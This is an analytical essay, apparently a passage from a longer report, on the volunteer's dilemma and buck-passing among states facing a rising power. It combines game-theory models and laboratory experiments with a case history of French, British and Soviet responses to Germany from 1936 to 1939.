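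Li mainly studies players that differ in ways everyone can see. One may have lower costs, another may be more impatient, and a third may have a reputation for caring more about the good. Each still knows privately how much it values the good, and some may not value it enough ever to provide it. A player that values the good at *v* and discounts the future at rate *r* loses *r*(*v* − *c*) for each unit of time it delays. This loss replaces *d* in the reasoning about A above, so players with high values act first.

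With three or more players, though, some may stay out of the contest at first. Suppose A borders R, B is a little further away and C is on the other side of the continent. Everyone knows that A and B are likely to care a lot. Even if C cares as much as anyone believes it could, it will wait at first because A or B is likely enough to act soon. C starts to consider acting only after the others have failed to act for some time. At most one player, the one with the strongest known motive, may act at the start.

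A reputation for caring about the good puts a player at a disadvantage. If two players privately value the good equally, but the others think one of them is more likely to value it highly, they wait longer in the hope that this player will provide it. That player then gains less from waiting and acts sooner. A threatened government therefore has some reason to look calmer than it is, which also makes it harder for the others to judge how dangerous R is.

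Bilodeau and Slivinski ask what happens when every state knows the others' costs and benefits. If the waiting game can go on forever, anyone might end up volunteering. If it has to end, the outcome is nearly always unique. Suppose R will be a danger for 20 years, stopping it costs 12, and its pressure costs A 6 a year, B 3 and C 1. A would gain by acting up to year 18, B up to year 16 and C up to year 8. If nobody has acted by year 16, only A still has a reason to, so A will. Just before year 16, B knows that A is about to act, so B waits. That leaves A to act at that moment too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier moment back to the first day. A therefore acts on the first day, and B and C contribute nothing.

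If players differ in only one respect, the volunteer is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one with the longest time horizon. Bilodeau and Slivinski's example is a university department, where professors close to retirement are less likely to agree to become chair. A government that expects to lose office next year has a similar reason to wait.

Like the spending model, the argument is too strong, because it implies that A would still pay for everything if B lost 5.9 a year instead of 3. The result also depends on every government knowing every other government's costs and time horizon exactly. When differences are small and governments face ordinary uncertainty, Li's staggered waiting is more believable. Large and obvious differences probably do settle who acts, since nobody expects a country as small as Luxembourg to carry out a bombing campaign.

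Bilodeau and Slivinski also assume that each player would rather have anyone else do the job than do it itself. If a state would rather strike than leave the job to a clumsier neighbour, the states no longer wait for each other, and the worry is instead that the most alarmed one will act too soon.

### When one state is not enough

Many ways of stopping a rising power require several states to act. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg 2025) cites a 1984 article by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal as the classic reference on threshold goods. Suppose *k* of *n* states must act, and a state that acts loses *c* even if too few others join.

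A state's action now makes a difference only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others act. With fewer, it pays for a failure, and with more, its help is superfluous. If each of the others acts with probability *p*, a state is indifferent when the chance of being decisive equals *c*/*b*. With three states, two of which are enough, the condition is

2*p*(1 − *p*) = *c*/*b*

When *c*/*b* is 0.25, there are two solutions in which states sometimes act. In one, each state acts with probability 85% and the coalition forms 94% of the time. In the other, each acts with probability 15% and the coalition forms 6% of the time. There is also a third equilibrium, in which nobody ever acts. When *k* is 2 or more, a state that expects nobody else to act cannot be decisive, so it has no reason to act, however valuable success would be and however small the cost. This equilibrium does not exist when one state is enough,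 because a state that expected the others to do nothing would act.

*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) examines which of these outcomes last when players gradually adopt whatever has worked better. Universal inaction and the outcome with many volunteers are both stable, and the outcome with few volunteers is the dividing line between them. In the example, three states that each think the others less than 15% likely to act will drift to complete inaction, while the same states with the same interests will drift up to an 85% chance of acting if they start slightly above 15%.

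Higher costs remove the good outcome. In this example, a neighbour's chance of being decisive is never above 50%, so acting is not worthwhile if it costs more than half the benefit. In the report's first example, the cost was 60% of the benefit. If stopping R took two of its three neighbours and acting cost each of them 30, the only symmetric equilibrium would be for none of them to act. Two neighbours who trusted each other completely would still act together to stop R.

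The main obstacle is now fear of acting alone rather than free-riding. Kurzban et al. (2001) note that public-goods researchers have used "fear" to mean either reluctance to contribute when others are not contributing or reluctance to see one's own contribution wasted. The second sense applies here. As with France in 1936, fear can be told apart from free-riding by how a state responds to a firm promise from an ally. When A learns that B will act, it relaxes if one state is enough, but joins in if two are needed and C is staying out.

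When two states must act to restrain a rising power, a state can promise to act only if another does, which removes its fear of acting alone and failing. That promise is useless when one state is enough, because each would wait for the other. The states may also quarrel over which of them gets to free ride.

Chen and colleagues propose a different solution, a reward that the volunteers share among themselves. A lone volunteer would collect all of it, so if the reward is worth slightly more than *c*, a state gains by acting alone and universal inaction is no longer stable. In the example with three states and a cost ratio of 0.25, a reward of just over *c* raises each state's probability of acting to about 91% and the coalition's chance of forming to 98%. The reward can come from outside or from compulsory contributions. Threatened states have no government above them to collect such contributions,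 so some state would have to volunteer to provide the reward, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

### What people do in the laboratory

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one person volunteered. Volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. The predictions in the table come from the formula above.

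| Share who volunteer | 3 players | 15 | 39 | About 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 5 euros, predicted | 29% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Cost 5 euros, actual | 31% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Cost 8 euros, predicted | 11% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Cost 8 euros, actual | 20% | 11% | 23% | 18% |

The model predicts behavior quite well for groups of three at the lower cost, but badly for large groups. It predicts that nearly half of the groups of 15 will fail even at the lower cost, yet every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. There were only twelve groups of 15 and two of each larger size, but about a fifth of people volunteered, and at that rate a group of 100 has almost no chance of failing. Large groups instead waste money through duplication. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid 5 euros for something that one person could have provided.

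Small groups often failed to produce a volunteer. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one, compared with predictions of 65% and 28%. A rising power usually has a handful of serious opponents, so these results are the more relevant ones.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds, which gave people time to learn. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts the theory. Ginzburg reports that this is the usual pattern in the experimental literature.

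Goeree and colleagues explain it by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes do not. Under the theory, each person in a group of 100 volunteers less than 1% of the time. If each person had even a 5% chance of volunteering by mistake, there would be no volunteer less than 1% of the time. They also found that some people volunteered much more often than others.

Campos-Mercade's experiment shows how much that variation matters. He assigned 80 people in Copenhagen to be bystanders or victims. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped or 20 seconds had passed. The first bystander to help gave up 4 of their 24 points. In the rounds he mainly analysed, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping, and choosing 20 meant never helping.

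| | 1 bystander | 2 bystanders | 4 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who never help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Average wait a bystander chooses | 5.55 s | 9.45 s | 10.97 s |
| Victims who get help | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| Average time before a victim gets help | 5.55 s | 4.21 s | 3.20 s |

Bystanders in larger groups waited longer, just as in the waiting game. Campos-Mercade argues that this is evidence of strategic waiting, because a person who merely felt less responsible in a crowd would help less often but have no reason to help later. Yet victims were more likely to get help when there were more bystanders. They also seemed to get it sooner, although the difference was not statistically significant.

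He attributes this to the roughly 30% of people who never helped in any situation. A victim with one bystander gets no help if that bystander is selfish, but the chance that four bystanders are all selfish is less than 1%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* found the same combination in a separate experiment on giving money away. Each person gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up better off.

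Extra bystanders help victims mainly because a lone bystander often does nothing. Extra neighbours may not help against R in the same way, because a lone neighbour would always act. If every player would act when alone, adding players can only lower the chance of success. Campos-Mercade (2020) compares groups with single people in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, and the outcome depends on how many people are willing to act. Adding neighbours is more likely to help if some would never act even when alone, because their leaders are pacifists, bankrupt or secretly sympathetic to R.

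Ginzburg suggests another reason why the prediction about group size fails. The standard game assumes that anyone who makes the effort succeeds, but real efforts can fail. His model concerns voters who check facts and pass them on. A larger network leaves more people informed when a little effort is usually enough, but fewer when success usually takes a lot of effort, because each person then cuts back so much. If this carries over to security, having more neighbours would help expose a secret arms programme but make it harder to destroy a well-defended one. This is a guess, but it fits the distinction in these models between contributions that take little effort and those that take a lot.

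Timing is harder to test, and the results are mixed. In *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008), members of nine-person groups could volunteer at any point while everyone's payoff shrank. They volunteered more readily when it cost less, and on average earlier than the theory predicted. They mostly failed to reach the efficient outcome, in which one person volunteers immediately and nobody else does.

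Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases the volunteer came forward at the last moment. This is close to what the formula implies if delay carries no penalty before a deadline, since *d* and *c*′ are then both zero and nobody has a reason to move early. About one group in six found no volunteer, even though everybody could watch the clock and see that nobody had moved.

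There is less evidence on thresholds. According to Kopányi-Peuker, J. Keith Murnighan and colleagues found that people were more willing to volunteer when the group needed more volunteers, but they asked about hypothetical situations and paid nobody based on the outcome. Bolle and Spiller report that people whose contribution was decisive once seem to expect it to be decisive again, even with new partners. If governments are similar, a coalition that has succeeded once may be easier to form again.

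Students playing for a few euros also know exactly how much they stand to gain. The bystanders in Campos-Mercade's experiment could see that the victim was losing a point a second. He made the danger obvious to exclude pluralistic ignorance, in which people see others doing nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong. Governments watching a rising power have no such certainty, and each may treat the others' calm as evidence that the threat is small. The laboratory results therefore probably understate how long states wait.

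Rivalry among the threatened actors may add to the delay. In *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, Lin and Wang (2013) had people play a two-player waiting game against another person or a computer. Players volunteered more readily when paired with the computer. Lin and Wang conclude that envy held players back, because they disliked paying for something that would leave another person ahead. This matches the second motive for buck-passing that Christensen and Snyder describe, the hope of gaining on a neighbour that does the fighting.

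Playing repeatedly with the same partner helps a great deal. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs, players with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering. When their costs differed, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer. Allies can likewise take turns patrolling a sea lane or hosting a garrison, but wars to stop R are probably too rare for A to fight one on the understanding that B will fight the next.

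## When waiting looks safe

The volunteer's dilemma takes it for granted that the threat is real and that everyone knows what ending it would cost. Governments have to guess at both. Suppose A can stop R today at a cost of 10. If A waits, there is a 60% chance that it will have to act after all, and by then the job will cost 25. A also cares slightly less about future costs than present ones, so it multiplies them by 0.9. On average, waiting costs A

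0.9 × 0.6 × 25 = 13.5

so A acts now. But if A sees a 30% chance that B or C will stop R in the meantime, waiting costs only 0.7 × 13.5 = 9.45, and A waits.

In general, A acts now only if

*k* < (1 − *h*) × *δ* × *p* × *K*

where *k* is the cost of acting now, *K* the cost of acting later, *p* the chance that A will need to act later, *δ* the weight A gives to future costs, and *h* the chance that another state does the job first. Buck-passing enters through *h*. Delay enters through the other three terms on the right, and any of them can make A wait even if it expects no help from anyone.

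| What changes | Cost of waiting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.50 | Acts |
| A sees a 30% chance that another state will act | 9.45 | Waits |
| A is rearming, so acting later will cost only 18 | 9.72 | Waits |
| The chance that A will need to act is only 40% | 9.00 | Waits |
| A's government expects to lose office and weights future costs at 0.65 | 9.75 | Waits |

Several small doubts can together lead a state to wait. Suppose A sees a 10% chance that another state will act, a 55% chance that it will need to act itself, and a later cost of 22. Waiting then has an expected cost of 9.80, so A waits. A would act if any one of the three doubts were removed, so it makes no sense to ask whether delay or buck-passing was the real reason.

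B and C can make the same calculation. If all three see a 30% chance that another will act, all three wait and nobody stops R. Each expected to lose 9.45 by waiting but loses 13.5, because neither of the others acts. If each has to defend itself later, they lose 40.5 in total, though any one of them could have stopped R at a loss of 10.

Governments that understood each other perfectly would not make this mistake, but by the formula for the volunteer's dilemma, three of them would still leave R alone 64% of the time. A, B and C cannot all be right if each waits because it expects another to act, but they may all be right to wait until rearming makes action easier, provided that R does not arm faster.

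The sums also depend on A still being able to stop R later. If waiting might leave A conquered, *K* has to include everything A would lose. With a *K* of 100, the loss from waiting is 54, and A should act unless it is at least 81% sure that somebody else will.

### When governments trust their defences

How much a state risks by waiting depends on how quickly it thinks R could win a war. Christensen and Snyder use this point to explain when each of Waltz's two failures occurs.

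If A's generals believe that defenders have the advantage, A expects B to hold R off alone, and expects the fighting to exhaust R even if R wins. Waiting therefore looks safe, and A passes the buck. If the generals believe that attackers have the advantage, A expects R to overrun B within weeks unless help arrives at once. A's own security depends on B, so A promises to fight from the first day, whatever the quarrel is about.

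The best evidence for this comes from Russia before 1914. In 1910 the Russian General Staff thought a war over the Balkans would begin with a German attack on Russia, yet it resisted a closer commitment to France. Within a few years it expected Germany to attack France first, and it tightened the alliance because it feared that France would collapse at once and leave Russia to face Germany alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

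France also became more willing to back Russia. It gave Russia very little support in the Bosnian crisis of 1909, but by 1912 it expected a war with Germany to be short and decisive, and the French defence minister reproached the Russian attaché for his government's weak response to Austrian mobilisation. Britain, protected by the Channel, at first sent an expeditionary force of only about four divisions in 1914. In the late 1930s, by contrast, governments that remembered the trenches expected defenders to be able to stop an attack, and most of them tried to leave the fighting to others.

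These beliefs were almost exactly wrong both times. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, and attackers were much better placed in the late 1930s than most governments realised. Christensen and Snyder offer two explanations without choosing between them. One is that leaders may have expected the next war to resemble the last one. The other is that armies tend to favour the offensive when civilians do not control them, and civilians had much more control in the 1930s than in 1914.

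It also matters whether the rising power shares the belief that defence has the advantage. In the late 1880s each of Germany's opponents looked too strong to conquer, and Germany attacked nobody. In the 1930s Germany's opponents rated defence more highly than Hitler did, so they were reluctant to attack him, but he was willing to attack their allies.

A government that does not want to fight also has a motive to believe that defence is strong. Christensen and Snyder admit that French estimates were often less a cause of buck-passing than "a manipulated rationalization of it". The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart first decided that Britain should stay out of a large land war in Europe, and only then worked out how tanks might help defenders. Christensen and Snyder answer that governments still had to justify their policies with such arguments and mostly acted in line with them. This is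 true, but it gives the beliefs a smaller role than the theory needs.

They also reject six other explanations for why alliances were so much looser in the 1930s than in 1914:

| Rival explanation | Christensen and Snyder's answer |
|---|---|
| France and the Soviet Union distrusted each other's ideology | Republican France and tsarist Russia had also been ideological opposites, and they formed a tight alliance |
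| New states in Eastern Europe separated the Soviet Union from Germany | Stalin still passed the buck after September 1939, when he shared a border with Hitler |
| Leaders had learned from 1914 that tight alliances cause wars | They found little evidence of this, though they did not look hard for it |
| Leaders dreaded the cost of another war | Bloodshed did not trouble Stalin, and France guaranteed Poland when it could have stood aside |
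| Germany was stronger relative to its opponents than in 1914 | Weak states choose passive defence only if they think defence works; otherwise they compensate by surprise attack |
| States resist when they expect to be the next target, and otherwise pass the buck | Russia committed itself more firmly once it expected Germany to attack France first |

The answer about Russia is convincing because it compares the same country facing the same enemy a few years apart. The answer about Stalin's border is weak. He gained that border through a deal with Hitler, so it hardly shows what he would have done if the Soviet Union had bordered Germany all along. The reply on ideology is only partly persuasive, because French conservatives had more reason to fear communism at home than they ever had to fear tsarism.

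Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging, the other half of the theory, is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War, its standard example. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain why European wars spread, not why they began. That describes most of their original article, but the article also attributes the First World War largely to alliances turning local disputes into global ones. Tierney does not directly challenge the claim about buck-passing, but Christensen and Snyder devised their theory to explain the contrast between the two world wars, so doubts about their account of the first leave the theory with less support.

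*Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (Richey, 2020) applies the theory to the rivalry between China and the United States. Richey thinks defence has the advantage in the region, so American allies are more likely to pass the buck than to chain themselves to Washington. Christensen and Snyder were more cautious about such cases. Their predictions assume that each state's neighbour is its enemy and its neighbour's neighbour is its friend, and they warned that this logic becomes less helpful where sea and air power matter more than armies.

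### Borders, strength and the hope of gain

Two threatened states with the same beliefs about war may still choose differently between balancing and buck-passing. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers generally prefer to pass the buck when they can, which is usually possible when no single state comes close to dominating the others. When one does, the choice depends mainly on how strong that state is and where its opponents are.

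Geography changes *p*, the chance that a state will have to act later. Suppose A borders R and puts this chance at 90%, while C is across a sea and puts it at 30%. With all other numbers the same, the expected loss from waiting is 20.25 for A and only 6.75 for C. C will wait even if it is certain that nobody else will act. A will act unless it thinks somebody else is more likely than not to do so. C can guess this about A, which gives C another reason to wait.

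Relative strength matters mostly through its effect on *h*. C can leave A to deal with R only if A has a real chance of stopping it. As R grows, that chance shrinks, until C has to help or face R alone. Mearsheimer therefore expects buck-passing to become rarer as the threatening state's share of power rises. But by the time the threatened states are frightened enough to join forces, R is much harder to stop.

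A state that passes the buck may also hope to profit. Suppose A sees only a 20% chance that B will fight R. A's expected loss from waiting is then 0.8 × 13.5 = 10.8, so A acts. If a long war between B and R would also weaken both, and A values that at 5, the expected loss falls to 10.8 − 0.2 × 5 = 9.8, and A waits. According to Christensen and Snyder, Britain planned in the First World War to save its own forces while France and Russia did most of the fighting, so that it would have the strongest army when peace was made. Britain gave up the plan in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia looked likely to collapse. This kind of gain depends on a long and even fight. If R wins quickly, A faces a stronger enemy and has one neighbour fewer.

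Some American writers openly recommend buck-passing. The National Interest's *Realism and Foreign Policy Strategies* argues that a great power's best strategy depends above all on its geography, and that the United States should "play hard to get". The think tank Defense Priorities describes a strategy of restraint in which the United States would save its resources by leaving regional states to maintain their own balance of power. Announcing such a policy has an advantage over practising it quietly, because B waits if it sees a 30% chance that the United States will stop R, but acts if it is sure that the United States will not. The advice works only where B is strong enough to stop R.

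### How many states it will take

So far each state has known the odds. In Savic and Shirkey's second model, several states face a challenge, and none of them is sure how serious it is.

R has made a move, such as occupying a strategic territory. Three quantities are fixed before play begins: α, how aggressive R is on a scale from 0 to 1; β, R's share of the power in the system; and γ, how much the move adds to that share. The threat is α(β + γ). If R is as aggressive as possible (α = 1), holds 40% of the power and gains another 20%, the threat is 0.6.

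Each of *N* equally strong states then has a fixed number of periods in which to balance, which it can do only once and cannot undo. A state that balances contributes *x* and pays *c*. If *n* states have balanced by the end, a state's payoff is

- (*n*/*N*)*x* + (*x* − *c*)*δ*<sup>t−1</sup> − α(β + γ) if it balanced in period *t*
- (*n*/*N*)*x* − α(β + γ) if it never did

The first term in each line is the benefit of the common defence, a public good. The middle term in the first line is the value of a state's own defence, which shrinks the longer the state waits.

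The minimal coalition is the *N*α(β + γ)/*x* states that must balance for the common defence to match the threat. With five states, an *x* of 1 and a threat of 0.6, three must balance.

Each state receives a private signal about whichever quantity is uncertain and learns more by watching the others. Suppose R is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and each signal is right 70% of the time. A receives a hostile signal and is 70% sure that R is hostile. If B and C do nothing, and A concludes that both received harmless signals, its confidence drops to 30%. But B and C may also have received hostile signals and be waiting for A. The states can share their signals through diplomacy, and Savic and Shirkey suggest that how honestly they do so depends on the burden of balancing and the size of the threat. A state that hopes others will do the balancing also has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

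Savic and Shirkey conclude from this model that uncertainty about R's capabilities does more harm than uncertainty about its intentions. If the five states know R's strength but not its intentions, three of them can form a coalition and wait to see what R wants. If they know that R is hostile but think its share of power could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the minimal coalition could be two, three or four states. No state then knows whether the coalition needs it, and each may gamble that the others are enough.

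This describes well how coalitions stall, but it does not prove the ranking. In the model, balancing is costly and cannot be undone, so three states that unite against a harmless R waste 3*c*. Uncertainty about strength can also be overcome if four states are willing to join, because a coalition of four is large enough in every case.

A bigger problem is that the threat appears in both lines of the payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state gains by balancing whenever *x*/*N* + (*x* − *c*)*δ*<sup>t−1</sup> is positive, however strong or aggressive R is. Taken literally, the payoffs imply that uncertainty about R cannot affect any state's decision, and that no state free-rides as long as *x* is larger than *c*. Savic and Shirkey clearly mean something else, because they call balancing against a harmless state a waste of resources. Their ranking therefore rests on the verbal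 argument about coalition size.

Savic and Shirkey's claim that states postpone more than they pass the buck has even less to do with their model. In the formula, delay could pay off only if *δ* were greater than 1, which they do not allow. They also write that delay does little harm when *δ* is close to 0, although such a *δ* makes a state's own defence almost worthless after the first period. They acknowledge that they discuss the benefits of delay without formally modelling them. That leaves their reading of British and French policy in the 1930s as the only support for the claim.

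The disagreement with Christensen and Snyder is also partly about words. They associate buck-passing with "strategies of limited liability", which include waiting to see how events develop before committing. Savic and Shirkey would classify much of that as delay.

Savic and Shirkey's third claim, that a commitment problem lies behind all balancing, comes from the earlier game with one threatened state. In that game, any strength R gains is a loss to A, so they already assume that R cannot promise not to use it. They also exclude the most obvious exception by definition, since they do not count it as balancing when a leader exaggerates a threat to justify an arms programme. The game with several states adds no support, because R makes no choices in it and cannot bargain.

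A real rising power chooses its moves. Savic and Shirkey point out in their discussion of the first game that an aggressive state will tend to prefer gains too small to justify a response, and that these can add up to a large advantage. A rising power with several neighbours should find this even easier, because it can also choose moves that leave each neighbour thinking that another is more directly affected.

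### Great powers that arm alone

Parent and Rosato (2015) argue instead, in *Balancing in Neorealism*, that over the past two centuries great powers have usually avoided alliances but have consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. In Savic and Shirkey's summary of the argument, great powers rarely choose buck-passing or bandwagoning because both are such poor options.

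The argument fits the inequality, because a government that trusts nobody puts *h* close to zero. In the opening example, A passes the buck only if it sees at least a 26% chance that another state will act, so it arms if it is suspicious enough. But suspicion helps only when one state's action is enough, not in the threshold case.

Savic and Shirkey reply that the 1930s fit Parent and Rosato's view poorly, because the Soviet Union sided with Germany while Britain and France put off confronting Germany. But one exception does not refute a claim that something rarely happens, and Parent and Rosato can accept that great powers delay.

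A better objection is that a great power can arm and pass the buck at the same time. Mearsheimer expects a buck-passer to build up its own forces so that the aggressor prefers to attack somebody else. If A doubles its army, keeps it behind its own border and lets R conquer C, it has matched its rival's strength but left the common task undone. Parent and Rosato's evidence therefore counts against the idea that great powers do nothing about a threat. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will protect other states, and it leaves out smaller states, which usually cannot match a rising power by arming alone.

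## Europe from 1936 to 1939

Between March 1936 and March 1939 Germany reoccupied the Rhineland, annexed Austria and broke up Czechoslovakia. France, Britain and the Soviet Union were all arming, as Parent and Rosato would expect, but none of them used force to stop Germany. Britain and France went to war only in September 1939, over Poland, and the Soviet Union fought Germany only after it was invaded in 1941.

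### The Rhineland, 1936

Parker writes in *The First Capitulation* that the reoccupation of the Rhineland moved both Germany's assembly area for an attack in the west and the line it could defend forward by about a hundred miles. French planners had already begun to discount the zone as a buffer because tanks and aircraft could cross it so quickly. The zone mattered more to Poland and Czechoslovakia, because as long as Germany had no forts on the Rhine, France could invade Germany if it attacked either of them.

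France had the only large army next to the Rhineland, but it was in poor condition. Savic and Shirkey report that it had 651,000 soldiers on paper but had properly trained only 195,000. France had cut its spending on weapons by 17% between 1930 and 1934. In 1935 the army had no anti-tank weapons, and its only tanks were about 200 badly built light ones meant for emergencies in the colonies.

France also had no force for a limited strike. French planners assumed that any war with Germany would be a general war, which France would begin on the defensive. A partial call-up, the *couverture*, would hold the eastern frontier for 17 days while the rest of the country mobilised. If France had sent those troops into the Rhineland and the Germans had gone on fighting, full mobilisation would have become very difficult. The government could therefore only protest or prepare for a general war.

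When the French cabinet met on March 7, General Gamelin insisted that any action required full mobilisation. He overestimated German strength and refused to count the Polish and Czechoslovak divisions on France's side. The Military History Institute's *Reoccupation of Rhineland, 7 Mar 1936*, a bibliography, lists the German troops who marched in as either 30,000 or 35,000. About 200,000 Nazi paramilitaries and labour-service men were already in the zone, and the French army staff put their number at 295,000 and classed them all as fully trained soldiers. The cabinet called out the *couverture*, the frontier covering force, but went no further. It referred the matter to the League of Nations, which did nothing.

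| Government | What acting would have meant | What it expected of the others |
|---|---|---|
| France | Full mobilisation for a war it expected to lose | Doubted that Britain would help |
| Britain | Fighting with a tiny army and an air force it thought far too weak | Feared that France would act and drag it in |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia | Facing Germany while France stayed behind its forts | Promised loyalty and waited for France to move |
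| Belgium | Fighting with an army that could not man all its own fortresses | Had ended its military agreement with France the day before |
| Italy | Siding with Britain, its opponent over Ethiopia | Had no reason to help, since France had sided with Britain |

British ministers had expected Germany to remilitarize the Rhineland. In February the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the French that the Rhineland was not a vital British interest. After German troops marched in, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wrote that Britain had been prepared to accept the end of the demilitarized zone eventually and objected mainly to how Germany had ended it. Britain was worried about Italy and Japan as well as Germany, and the Treasury had said that the country could not afford to prepare adequately for both Germany and Japan. Eden's main concern during the crisis was to discourage France from fighting.

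France never formally asked for British support. Gamelin hoped instead to use the crisis to get British help with French rearmament. The French prime minister, Albert Sarraut, hinted in parliament that France would have accepted the remilitarisation if Germany had negotiated it.

This is close to the threshold game in which no state acts because none expects the others to act. France's eastern allies waited for France, and France would not move without Britain. Unlike the states in the model, Britain did not want the others to act.

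### Czechoslovakia and Munich, 1938

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 without a fight, which exposed Czechoslovakia's weakly fortified southern border. Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population and most of the country's fortifications. France and the Soviet Union both had alliances with Czechoslovakia, but the Soviet Union had to help only if France did so first, and Britain had made no commitment to defend the country.

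The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, told the British in April that Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia and that this was only his first step. Over the summer his foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, asked the United States, Britain, Romania, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Poland for help. The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, promised to fight if France did, but he did not expect it to. He planned to use the crisis to take the Czechoslovak district of Teschen, which Poland did in October.

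By now France's inaction over the Rhineland in 1936 was hurting its credibility with possible allies. According to Savic and Shirkey, the Romanian foreign minister asked the French how they would defend Romania if they had not been able to defend themselves on March 7. When a state waits, its possible partners expect it to wait again, which makes it harder to form a coalition that needs several members.

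The Soviet government evaded requests for help from the Czechoslovak president, Edvard Beneš, on September 19 and 20. It mobilised more than 40 divisions but kept this secret until September 25. It offered unconditional help on October 3, when the Germans already held the Czechoslovak defences. Its army would in any case have had to cross Poland or Romania. Poland mobilised to keep the Soviets out because it feared they would take back land that Poland had won in 1919 and 1920. The Romanian foreign minister claimed, not very believably, that his country's railways could carry only one Soviet division every 20 days.

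The British cabinet decided unanimously on August 30 not to fight if Germany invaded Czechoslovakia. The prime ministers of Australia and South Africa also urged concessions. If France went to war anyway, Britain would offer ships, aircraft and two divisions. On September 12 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the French that he could not say what Britain would do or when. Two days later Bonnet told the British minister in Paris that France would accept any solution that avoided war. Three French ministers, including Bonnet, threatened to resign if Daladier stood firm. Britain and France then pressed Beneš to give up the Sudetenland. At the end of the month they settled the terms with Hitler and Mussolini at Munich, without Czechoslovakia taking part.

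Both governments expected a war to go very badly, partly because they had the numbers wrong.

| Germany in 1938 | British estimate | French estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 89 | 116 | 72 |
| Front-line aircraft | 3,200 | 2,760 | 1,669 |
| Share of front-line aircraft that were modern | | 85% | 50% |
| Aircraft built per month | | 1,000 | 450 |

Germany had 3,267 aircraft in total, so the British may have counted nearly the whole fleet as front-line. Germany had pilots for only 1,080 of the aircraft. Its invasion plan left between five and ten divisions facing France, depending on the account, and it had finished 1,000 of the 10,000 bunkers planned in the west. Some German generals, including Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, warned Hitler that summer that he risked a serious defeat.

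The British credited France with 53 divisions and Czechoslovakia with 21. With Britain's own two, the total was 76, slightly more than Germany really had. However, the British thought France could field only 30 to 40 of its divisions, though it fielded 110 less than a year later.

Even so, better intelligence might not have changed the outcome. Gamelin thought France could launch only a limited offensive, and he expected Czechoslovakia to hold out for days or weeks. The French air force chief reported that 700 of his 1,126 planes were operational and that only 27 of those were modern. These shortages did not result from mistakes about Germany. Daladier told the British in April that the political situation determined the military one.

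Both governments also believed that time was on their side. The French cabinet thought it needed at least 18 months to close the gap in the air. In mid-September the United States announced that, if war broke out, its neutrality law would stop it from delivering 200 planes that France had ordered. This gave France another reason to avoid war that autumn.

### Poland and the Soviet Union, 1939

On March 15, 1939, German troops entered Prague. Until then Hitler had claimed territory on the ground that its people were Germans, which he could not say of the Czechs. On March 31 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, promised to support Poland if it had to fight for its independence, and France joined the promise. Neither country could send an army to Poland, so the guarantee could protect it only by deterring Hitler or through a French attack on Germany from the west.

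The guarantee to Poland also reduced Stalin's need for an alliance. Germany could hardly invade the Soviet Union without crossing Poland or Romania, which received a similar guarantee in April, and Britain and France had now promised to fight if it tried. In the inequality from the previous section, the chance that another state would resist Germany had risen sharply, so waiting was less risky for Stalin.

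Stalin already suspected that the Western powers were doing the same to him. In a speech on March 10 he said that his country must not let itself be drawn into a war by powers accustomed to having others pull their chestnuts out of the fire. He had reason to suspect them. Eden had hoped in 1936 that Germany would move east, according to Savic and Shirkey, and the French had preferred that direction too.

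In April 1939 the Soviet government proposed a three-way alliance with Britain and France. Britain first asked instead for a one-sided Soviet promise to help if Britain and France were already at war. It accepted the principle of mutual help by the end of May, but the talks dragged on through the summer. The British and French military missions travelled to Leningrad by slow ship, and the head of the British mission arrived without written authority to sign anything.

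On August 14, 1939, the Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, asked the British and French delegations whether his troops could cross Poland and Romania to meet the Germans, and they had no answer. Poland refused, as it had in 1938, because it doubted that the Red Army would leave. This commitment problem between two threatened states blocked the coalition as surely as a dispute over who should bear the burden of resisting Germany.

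Hitler could offer Stalin more than Britain and France could. On August 23 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol that assigned eastern Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and part of Romania to the Soviet sphere. The pact gave Stalin territory and kept him out of an early war in which his army, allied with Britain and France, would have done much of the fighting on land.

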